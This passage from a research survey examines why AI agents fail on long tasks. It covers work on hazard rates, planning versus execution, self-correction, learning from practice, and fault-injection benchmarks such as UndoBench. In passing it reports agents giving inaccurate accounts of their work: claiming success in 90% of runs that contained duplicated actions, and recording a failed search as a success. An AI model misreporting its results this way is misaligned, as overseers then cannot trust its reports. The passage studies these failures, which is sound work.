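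Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that if a logistic curve has an 80% horizon less than a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The results for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all meet this condition. Zhao also simulated tasks with constant hazards and mixed difficulty, and a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, even lower than the typical value that persuaded Ord that hazards fall.

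METR's data suggest that tasks differ a great deal. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human.

Repeated runs can also help separate a changing hazard from mixed difficulty. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the two successes are more likely, the hazard rises with length. Zhao made this kind of comparison with METR's data and found no evidence of falling hazards. For nine of the ten leading models in *Time Horizon 1.1*, the estimates pointed to rising hazards. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, there was no clear result for any of the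 ten.

The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic in which each value depends on the one before. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but got the same 24 steps right in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96. An apparently rising hazard could therefore mean that longer tasks are harder from the start. These were arithmetic problems rather than agent tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to METR's tasks.

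When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to about its level on the short task. Dividing a long task into parts might therefore help an agent that can reliably check each intermediate result.

Zhao recommends that benchmarks record at fixed points whether each run is still correct, which would show where failures begin. Evaluators would still have to read the runs to see whether an agent noticed a mistake and tried to fix it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers read about 30 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and a similar number by a newer model. The newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake, while GPT-4 more often repeated actions that had already failed. But a sample of failed runs leaves out runs in which an agent recovered and finished the task.

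## Experiments that separate planning from execution

A success curve doesn't show why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In the mouse experiment, for example, an agent could produce the reversed table for any of four reasons. Its plan may have left out opening the text file that explains the labels. The plan may have been good, but the agent mixed up the groups when it wrote the code. It may have read the file but lost track of the information by the time it needed it. Or interpreting the sample sheet may be so hard that the agent would get it wrong even if that were the whole task.

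To tell these explanations apart, researchers control for some of them. They can give the agent a complete plan, replace its history with a correct one, or test it on the same step both alone and within a larger project. If the agent succeeds once it has the plan or the corrected history, its earlier failure was at least partly due to lacking it.

### Supplying the plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that leaves the model nothing to plan. They call carrying out the steps of a plan execution. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn t it receives one word, k_t, looks up the word's number, D[k_t], and adds it to a running total:

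S_t = S_(t−1) + D[k_t]

The dictionary contains the knowledge the model needs and the words give it the plan, so a wrong total must be an execution error. The steps are also all of the same kind, so the researchers can lengthen the task without adding harder steps.

Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families took the test and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

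Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the model adds the new number correctly, whether or not the previous total was right. Turn accuracy fell as the task went on. It would have stayed level if mistakes had only compounded at a constant rate.

### Mistakes in the context

Turn accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100.

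Both explanations were partly right. Even with an entirely correct history, models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the number of wrong answers in the history increased, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Length had almost no effect on very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which had near-perfect accuracy after 100 correct turns, but they were still less accurate after a history of mistakes.

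This may be because language models first learn to continue a text in the most likely way. If a conversation is full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. This would also explain why larger models are still affected, since they are better at picking up patterns in their context.

Versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The training may have made the models favor a correct answer over a likely one. But the conversation doesn't keep their reasoning from earlier turns, and they didn't refer to their old answers when reasoning about a new one, so they may have been starting afresh each time. Removing the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models without the training, which supports this second explanation.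 Prompting those models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning, and asking them to check their answers only partly helped.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. However, this test is easier than a task in which each step depends on the result of the last, because a model can add up a long list in separate parts.

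These experiments show that execution can fail even when planning does not, but not that execution is the usual cause of failure in practice. In real work, an agent with access to Python would use it to add the numbers, and would have many more actions to choose from. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including the household game ALFWorld. Their main task, however, penalizes recovery. A model that noticed an old mistake and returned to the true total would lose credit for that turn, because its new total would not equal its previous total plus the new number.

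Newer models provide some evidence that a fresh start helps. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) had agents build whole programs, and those that restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than those that kept their history. But an empty conversation is both shorter and free of mistakes, so this result doesn't show which of the two matters. A fresh start also helped in Zhao's arithmetic chains, but that result is ambiguous for the same reason.

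### The same work alone and inside a project

The steps of a real project differ in difficulty, but researchers can still compare results on the same step under different conditions. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) does this with 32 everyday projects from people with diverse backgrounds. Agents carry out the projects in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Later parts of a project depend on earlier decisions, values and files, and a run can take thousands of steps. The strongest model completed 31.5% of subtasks in a minimal scaffold and 38.5% in a more developed one, but no agent completed a whole project.

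Chua then set some of the subtasks on their own, with the same scoring criteria, and found that agents did "substantially worse" on them inside the projects. The work was the same, so a few hard steps can't explain the difference. But inside a project the agent also has a longer history, has to decide what to do next, and may be working from its own faulty files. In the mouse example, an agent given a correct gene table might do the pathway analysis perfectly, then get it wrong in the full project only because it had misread a column several hours earlier. The comparison measures how much worse agents do inside a long project, but it doesn't separate the effects of planning, memory and earlier mistakes. The projects also aren't scientific, so the difference could be quite different in size in a data analysis.

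Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured a similar drop in programming and identified a cause for part of it. They turned the histories of 140 public software projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request asks the agent to change the code that resulted from the previous requests. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never learns the result. Ten models from 2026 completed an average of 95% of requests when given each one separately. Within the chains, they completed between 66% and 84%, depending on the model.

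The same models completed 51% of whole chains. Compounding alone would produce a larger drop from 95%, because an agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request has only a 36% chance of completing 20 without a failure. In the experiment, 39% of chains had no failures, and the rest of the 51% had failures that the agent repaired by the end. The lower success rate on individual requests is better evidence that chains are harder.

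Each request began in a new conversation, so self-conditioning can't be the reason. To confirm that mistakes in the code were responsible, Cuadron and Gupta had agents carry out the same request on different starting code. When an agent's own earlier code had passed all its tests, the agent did nearly as well as on the human developers' code, with a gap of less than 4 percentage points for every model tested. When the code contained a mistake that nobody had pointed out, agents failed 9 to 19 points more often than on the developers' code. Mistakes also added up. Claude Opus 5 completed 96% of requests that built on no failed requests and 61% of those that built on three or more, though the second group probably contains more of the difficult projects.

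On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 16% of chains, and all ten failed another 16%. If failures were spread at random, we would expect fewer than one chain in either group. Some failures on long chains therefore come from single requests that are hard for every model, and undetected mistakes make later requests harder.

The chains test only part of planning. The researchers fixed the order of the requests and described each one, so the agent had to plan how to make each change but did not have to decide which changes the project needed.

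### Lengthening a task

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens short tasks in controlled ways. It measures a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, H*, the smallest number of useful actions an ideal agent would need. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H* of 8.

Wang and colleagues lengthen tasks by two methods. Depth extension adds necessary steps to a single task, such as permission checks before changing a file:

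H*(s) = H*_base + Δ(s)

Here s is the level of extension, and Δ(s) is the number of added actions, which grows with s. Breadth extension joins s separate tasks into one:

H*(s) = H*_1 + … + H*_s + ε(s)

The extra term ε(s) covers the work of managing several goals. For example, a robot that has stacked some cubes may have to check that it didn't knock them over while doing the next task.

The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks, using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. In every domain, success dropped sharply once tasks were extended past a certain point. The drop came very early for web tasks, and robot tasks also got steeply harder from the start. For operating-system and database tasks, the drop came later.

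These results don't isolate length, because the added steps bring new sub-goals and conditions that also make the task more complicated. Each level keeps all the tasks from the level below, which prevents a change in the type of task, but the tasks it adds could be harder for reasons other than length. Adding whole tasks can also produce a steep drop by itself, because the chances of success on each task multiply. Wang and colleagues consider breadth extension better suited to web and robot tasks, and depth extension to the other two. Success rates on web and robot tasks may have collapsed sooner partly because each level added an entire task, compared with one to three actions in the other two.

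The researchers had a language model sort the failed runs into seven categories of cause, such as planning errors, false assumptions and forgotten instructions. They report that planning and memory problems come to dominate as tasks get longer, and conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix them. On 40 test runs, the language model's labels agreed well with a human expert's (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Two human experts agreed less well with each other, at 0.61, so the categories leave room for interpretation. Nobody corrected the plans and ran the agents again, so it is unknown how many of the runs labelled as planning errors would have succeeded with a better plan.

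### Finding hidden rules

In the tasks so far, the agent knows what it is supposed to produce. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests exploration, where the agent has to work out how its environment behaves. In one of three environments, the agent moves around a grid on which five letters have hidden effects on its score and energy. In another, it submits pairs of letter sequences and tries to infer the five rules that transform them. In the third, it crosses alien organisms that carry three copies of each gene and has to explain how they inherit their traits. A language model grades the agent's final description of the rules. Human participants scored higher than all five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

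More steps did not reliably improve scores. GLM-4.5's average score on the grid peaked at 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. In the genetics laboratory, it did best with 25 steps, the smallest number tried. When agents could decide when to stop, some gave up early. DeepSeek-V3 made 12 tool calls in the genetics laboratory instead of 71, yet scored slightly higher.

Luo and colleagues attribute many failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent settles on an early assumption or habit and doesn't reconsider it. The AI research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did something similar when they dropped most of their ideas within hours. The evidence in *UltraHorizon* comes from reading runs and from a fall in token entropy, meaning the model's next words became more predictable over a run. Entropy is weak evidence because an agent's text would also become more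 predictable if it were learning the rules or repeating the same kind of move. A more practical finding is that GLM-4.5 made better use of extra steps when the scaffold cleared the conversation as the context window filled and had the model reread its notes. Like restarting the coding agents, this both removes old assumptions and shortens the context.

Luo and colleagues also tried to isolate the role of task length by varying the number of letters with hidden effects. GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% with one letter to 14.1% with two, 9.4% with three, 7.0% with four and 5.6% with five. They conclude that the main difficulty may be sustaining the work over a long task rather than inferring each rule.

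The scores don't support this very well. Each correct rule is worth 20 points, and the percentages are shares of a maximum that rises with every letter. In points, GLM-4.5 earned about 6.9 with one letter and 5.6 with each number of letters from two to five. It therefore found about 0.3 rules per run regardless of how many there were, and the percentage fell mainly because the maximum rose. Even with one letter and unlimited attempts, the agent earned only about a third of the points, so inferring a single rule was hard for it. Adding rules also increases both the amount to discover and the length of the task, so the experiment would not have isolated length even if the score had collapsed.

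### Conflicting diagnoses

These studies disagree on whether planning or execution is the main source of failure. Sinha and colleagues emphasise execution, while Wang and colleagues emphasise planning and memory. Each result depends partly on the study's design, because an experiment that supplies the plan can't detect planning failures, and a judge that reads failed runs can find a flaw in almost any plan.

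The papers also define planning and execution errors differently. In one of HORIZON's examples, an agent has to find the answer with the most votes but doesn't switch the page from "New" to "Top", so it cites the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues count this as a planning error. If the agent had been following a plan that included sorting by votes, Sinha and colleagues would call the same omission an execution error.

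A similar dispute surrounds a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues, in which reasoning models solved short versions of tasks but failed at longer ones. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the failures as a limit on the models' reasoning. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models followed a correct plan for many steps before failing, so they must have had the plan and made a mistake in executing it. That is plausible, but a model could also lose track of a plan it once had, which would be a failure of memory.

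A more useful test is to supply part of the plan in a realistic task and measure how much the agent improves. In *LongCLI-Bench*, most programming tasks stalled before they were 30% complete. Giving agents a human plan helped more than giving them a chance to correct themselves. This suggests that planning was a weakness, although a human plan may also contain knowledge about the solution.

Chen (2026), in *Take It From Here*, found a much smaller benefit from giving agents a correct list of requirements. The agents took over software projects and had to work out from a long record of past conversations what the program should now do. They fully delivered the requested change in 4.95% of runs without the list and 8.11% with it (11 and 18 of 222 runs). The programs still built 96% of the time, and existing features usually kept working, but only 9% of runs passed the tests for the new behaviour.

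Misunderstanding the requirements was therefore not the only obstacle, and probably not the largest. But an agent given a list of requirements still has to plan which parts of the program to change and how. Some tests may also have checked for details that the list left out, as in the faulty coding benchmarks.

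## Experiments on self-correction, with and without feedback

A plan or a list of requirements helps an agent before it makes a mistake. Other experiments test whether the agent can correct a mistake it has already made. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides this task into three abilities: detecting that something is wrong, locating the mistake, and correcting it. In the mouse experiment, detection means noticing the deleted gene's odd activity, location means tracing it to the "group" column rather than, say, to a failed deletion, and correction means swapping the labels and redoing the analysis.

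Self-correction also depends on what prompts it. In intrinsic self-correction, the model reviews its own work without new information. In correction with feedback, a failing test, an error message or a person indicates that the work is wrong. An agent that repairs its code after a failing test might never have detected the fault without the test, and a detailed error message may also narrow down where the fault is.

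### Reviewing an answer without feedback

In an influential 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues asked models of the time to review their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Accuracy did not reliably improve. Some earlier studies had found gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which a user who doesn't have those answers can't do.

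Review can even lower accuracy, because a model may change right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a model's accuracy is a, and that review fixes a fraction f of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of its right ones. Its accuracy after review is

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

so review helps only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab. The more accurate the model, the fewer wrong answers it has to fix and the more right ones it has to lose.

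Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, fit this pattern. Five models that answered without extended reasoning improved 233 answers on review and worsened 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to begin with. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had objected to something correct, so good error detection includes recognising when nothing is wrong.

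### The accuracy-correction paradox

Li gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems each and collected their wrong solutions. Li then asked each model whether its solution was correct, and separately asked it to check the solution and fix any errors. In another condition, Li also gave the model its own guess about where the error was as a hint.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected | Corrected with hint |
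|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |

DeepSeek, the most accurate model, corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites this as a general finding that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate. But DeepSeek's rate is based on five corrections, and three more would have removed the difference between it and GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate, from 6% to 35%, also contains GPT-3.5's entire interval.

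Even a reliable difference would not show that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves, because each model was working on its own errors. Suppose every model can fix 35% of arithmetic slips and 10% of misread problems. A weak model that makes 120 slips and 48 misreadings will fix 28% of its errors. A strong model that makes 6 slips and 24 misreadings will fix 15%, although it is just as good at fixing each kind. Li proposes a similar explanation, that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, though the models themselves classified the errors. A fairer test would give every model the same wrong solutions, but then the models would not be correcting their own work.

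A model's accuracy affects whether a review is worth the risk. DeepSeek had 470 right answers, so changing six of them (1.3%) to wrong ones would have outweighed its five corrections. GPT-3.5 could have changed 45 of its 332 right answers (14%) to wrong ones and still broken even. Li tested only wrong solutions, so the results don't show how many right answers either model would have changed.

The detection rates have the same gap, since a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Claude 3 Haiku detected 15 errors but corrected 43, so it must have fixed many it had failed to detect when asked directly. It may have solved those problems again and got different answers. The effect of the hints is also hard to interpret. Li writes that they hurt all the models, but DeepSeek corrected more errors with them. The other two may have done worse because their hints pointed to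 the wrong step.

### What reasoning models have changed

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason often check and revise their work before giving a first answer, so a request for review comes after any checking they have already done. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a request still helps, using thirteen recent models from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families at high reasoning effort.

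Each model had to choose the best of four designs for part of a system that runs language models for many users. It could consult a simulator in which the researchers had planted a flaw. The flaw always changed the simulator's predictions, but the design the simulator recommended was still the best one on half of the 58 problems, so a model could not do well by always trusting the simulator or always rejecting its advice. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered, without telling it whether it had been right.

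Over three attempts at each problem, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong, which raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong, a gain of one point. The word "cannot" in Huang and colleagues' title is therefore too strong for some current models, but others still lose most of the benefit by changing right answers to wrong ones.

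Models still chose the wrong design in about a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the flaw. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate models, found the flaw nearly every time but sometimes overreacted to it by rejecting a good recommendation. In *GeneBench-Pro*, by contrast, models often noticed a warning sign and did too little about it.

The gains may come from new work rather than from reconsidering the first answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had read the flawed part of the simulator's code in only 4% of first turns, but in 80% of conversations by the end, so the request for review seems to have prompted it to do work it had skipped. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether a second, independent attempt would have helped as much. They also did not compare models before and after reasoning training, so other differences from the 2023 models, such as size, could explain the improvement.

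### Correction after failing tests

*LongCLI-Bench* allows a direct comparison between test feedback and human help. It draws its 20 tasks from 958 computer science assignments and 50 workflows from real research and engineering, leaving out tasks that OpenAI's Codex agent could already do or that were hard to grade consistently. The projects average 104 files and over 15,000 lines of code, and an expert would need more than 1,000 minutes for a typical task. An agent passes only if its program meets every new requirement and all the existing features that the tests cover still work.

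None of the nine combinations of model and scaffold passed more than 16.7% of single attempts. Half of all runs earned less than 30% of the available credit for new requirements, and the share of such runs ranged from 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 65% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Two of the best agents were then tested with several kinds of help. In the self-correction condition, an agent received the test results after each round and could try again, for three rounds in total. In the planning condition, it began with a human-written plan without code. In the guidance condition, it could ask a person for advice up to three times, but the person refused any request for code.

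| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| At least one pass in three separate attempts | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Three rounds with test feedback | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Human guidance | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Human plan and guidance | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Test feedback more than doubled one agent's pass rate and more than tripled the other's, although the paper's abstract calls the gains from self-correction "marginal". Three separate attempts helped much less, so most of the improvement did not come from extra tries. Pass rates were less than five percentage points higher with a human plan than with test feedback, but the agents finished sooner with a plan. GPT-5.3-Codex took 11 minutes instead of 27, and Claude Opus 4.6 took 15 instead of 44.

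The feedback also came from the benchmark's own tests, so the agents learned which requirements they had not met. Someone who asks an agent to write new software rarely has such a complete set of tests. The test results may have revealed details that the instructions left unclear, in which case the agents were partly learning what the tests checked for.

Later rounds can break working features, but these results show no consistent trend. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all existing features intact in 95% of tasks after the second round and 90% after the third, a difference of one task. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 95% to 100% over the same rounds.

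The researchers also read 50 failed runs. Often the agent met an error, made a superficial change, reran the same command and got the same error, repeating this until it ran out of steps. In other runs it edited the code when the fault was in the environment. Because the error messages already showed that something was wrong, the agents' difficulty was in finding the cause.

These results date from February 2026, and the pass rates probably understate what current agents can do. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) tested ten models, also from an earlier generation, on chains of Python tasks. Each model had one chance to correct its code after a failed test. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and also repaired the largest share of its failures, contrary to the accuracy-correction paradox. Some smaller models also repaired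 their failures well but completed shorter chains. As in Li's experiment, the models were repairing different failures, and a model that fails early has less code to search for the error.

### Learning over repeated attempts

An agent might also use what went wrong in one attempt to do better in the next. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench to test this. An agent repeatedly plays the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game in which it can achieve up to 21 objectives. It can take notes, and only its final playthroughs count towards its score.

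In the first tests, scores stayed flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 objectives. The agents kept making the same tactical mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue (the game's version of damage) per round, compared with 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few of the possible decks of cards. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes did not fully explain the low scores. Epoch later found that a more detailed guide helped more.

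A high score can come from skill at the start as well as from practice. To separate them, Epoch calculates a learning score

L = S₁₀ − S₂

where S₁₀ is the better score from the last two of ten playthroughs. S₂ is the better score when the agent has only two playthroughs and knows that both count. In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, as Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5's gain may therefore have depended on the setting, but the flat scores of July no longer describe the best models.

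The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch measured human learning as the difference in performance between each person's first two games and their scored games at the end. Epoch notes that this may overstate how much they learned, because the first games didn't count and people may have used them to explore.

Scores also depend on how the scaffold handles memory. GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the scaffold compressed its history at 250,000 tokens instead of waiting until the context window was almost full. With the same change, Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower. An outside audit found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested having agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether they do this unprompted.

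### Lessons that don't transfer

An agent that replays one game can reuse very specific lessons. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether lessons from failures also help with new tasks. They used household games, customer service, online shopping and other web tasks. For each model, they selected tasks it had failed three times in a row. The agent attempted these one after another and recorded lessons from its failures as notes, a skills document or guidance in its scaffold. The researchers did not show it the grader's verdicts or let it learn from occasional successes.

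After each update, the agent retried the tasks it had just failed and solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of them, depending on the model and which of the four websites it was using. Some of these successes may have been luck, since an agent that solves a task one time in ten will still fail it four times in a row about two-thirds of the time. On new tasks, most agents did no better than before, and some did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on new shopping tasks fell from 31% to 24%. Some agents improved, such as Qwen3.5-27B, which rose from 22% to 32% on the same tasks with a different method.

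Many of the lessons were wrong. One agent had to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers in order, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and used up its remaining steps looking for the lamp. In the lesson it recorded, the agent described the exhaustive search as a success. Human reviewers of GPT-5.6 Sol's updates on the household tasks found that the model had blamed the wrong cause in 31% of them and credited something that had contributed to the failure in 21%.

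When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that people had verified as correct, agents repaired slightly more of the original failures. But in four of five tests, they did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons. The lessons were often tied to details of the task they came from. Showing agents the grader's feedback, or letting them return to a failed task to investigate, improved results on new tasks only modestly.

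Learning from successful runs helped much more. A successful run shows a complete sequence of actions that works, while a failed run may show only one thing to avoid. However, the successful runs came from tasks the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failed runs came from tasks it had never solved. Lessons from the easier tasks may have transferred better partly because more of the new tasks resembled those easier tasks.

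## Experiments that inject faults to test recovery

An agent that fails a task three times in a row, like the ones in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, may be unable to recover from its mistakes or unable to do the task at all. Researchers can separate these explanations by choosing tasks that the agent can do and then breaking something on purpose. In these fault-injection experiments, a tool might time out, return half the data or stop working. The researchers know what went wrong and when, and they can give every agent the same fault.

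### Paired runs

An agent's score under faults isn't enough to measure how well it recovers. Suppose two agents each complete 45% of tasks when a tool fails. Without the fault, the first completes 90% and the second 50%. The first agent loses half of its successes to the fault and the second loses only a tenth, so the second is much better at recovering.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measure this difference with paired runs. An agent attempts each task twice from the same starting state and with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. For pair i, C_i is 1 if the normal run succeeds and F_i is 1 if the faulted run succeeds. The conditional recovery rate counts only the pairs in which the normal run succeeded:

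conditional recovery = Σ C_i F_i / Σ C_i

In the main study, agents succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs, or 83.5%. In 1,124 of those 2,406 cases, they also succeeded in the paired run with an injected fault, so conditional recovery was 46.7%. Dividing by all 2,880 pairs would give 39.0%, but that figure would also count failures at the task itself as failures to recover.

The two runs in a pair can also differ by chance. If an agent passes a task 70% of the time at random and the fault makes no difference, its conditional recovery will still be only 70%. In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which ran each experiment three times, all three runs of a task ended the same way in only 75% of cases. Chance is a smaller problem in *UndoBench*, where normal runs always succeeded on eight of the 12 workflows and always failed on a ninth. Running each task a second time without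 the fault would measure the effect of chance directly.

Tests of whether agents notice faults need a similar control. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares detection with a fault-free baseline to account for false alarms.

### A double charge

*UndoBench* has 36 business workflows, such as renewing subscriptions, changing databases and escalating support tickets. The main study uses 12 of them and one kind of fault, the lost acknowledgement. For example, an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer for a subscription. The service takes the money, but the network drops its reply, so the agent sees only a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. If the agent sends the request again, the customer pays twice. A grader that checked only whether the subscription was active would pass this run, so Sah and colleagues also log every change that reaches the service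 and fail any run with a duplicate.

They compared three ways of handling the fault. In the simplest, the scaffold repeated a failed call up to three times, which duplicated a change in 53.3% of runs. The second labelled each request with an idempotency key, which lets the service recognise and ignore repeats. On the subscription workflow, keys raised conditional recovery from 40% to 100%. However, only three of the 12 workflows used services that supported keys, so overall recovery rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%. The third kept a local record of the agent's actions but could not query the service to find out what had happened, and it did about as well as simple retries.

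The average of 46.7% depends heavily on which services the designers included, because conditional recovery with simple retries was 0% on five workflows and 100% on three. It is also weak evidence about the models' judgement, because the scaffold did the retrying. In a follow-up with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, Sah and colleagues added support for keys to every service and left the models unchanged. Conditional recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates.

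Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs. Sah and colleagues tested this with the same two commercial models on four multi-step workflows. They added a method that checks whether the change went through before repeating the call.

| When the fault struck | Recovery with simple retries | Recovery with a check before retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
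| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 75% |

An agent can safely repeat an interrupted call if nothing has changed yet. If the change is complete, the agent needs to find that out, and if it is half finished, the agent also needs a way to clean up. In one workflow, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked later commands, and checking did not remove it. Checking led to recovery only in a cloud deployment, where it showed that the new service already existed and the agent could continue from there.

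Stronger models can avoid most duplicate actions when they can check whether the first attempt worked. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, told frontier models to perform each action exactly once. They duplicated 0.5% of the actions whose acknowledgement was lost when an immediate check could reveal what had happened, but 56% when the original request was still in transit and a check would find nothing yet. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

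Recovery requires finding out whether an interrupted action happened, as well as preventing duplicates. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed the same recorded model responses through several versions of a scaffold and crashed it just after an action took effect. One version had protection against duplicates but no step for checking the target system to see what had happened. It produced no duplicates, but the outcome remained unresolved in all 100 of these crashes.

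The main *UndoBench* study used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. More capable models may not do better with the same scaffold, since the two commercial models recovered in only about 21% of pairs with simple retries. A bigger limitation is that the workflows are short, averaging 1.5 tool calls in normal runs. The benchmark therefore mostly tests how an agent handles one interrupted action, not whether it can repair a mistake that hours of later work depend on.

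### Blocking the planned route

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent needs a new plan, whereas a lost acknowledgement leaves the existing plan sound. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it searches by describing the information it has or needs. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine tool calls, and the researchers computed the valid routes in advance.

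Researchers block a route by replacing a tool it depends on. For example, an agent that needs the status of a refund may get a tool that returns an error message, one that gives the status as "tuna", or one that looks up the status of the order instead. At least one valid route always remains.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks without blocking, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. Its conditional recovery on the longest route was therefore at most 11.4 / 51.9, or 22%. But longer routes are harder even when nothing goes wrong, and accuracy in the tests without blocking also fell as the shortest solution got longer. To isolate recovery, Liu and colleagues would need to test agents on the longest route alone, with no faulty tools to mislead them.

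When an agent gave a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times in a run, but most models improved by less than five percentage points. In *LongCLI-Bench*, by contrast, repeated attempts with test results more than doubled pass rates. This may be because test results help an agent find the fault, while an instruction to keep exploring only indicates that the answer is wrong.

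### Loud and silent faults

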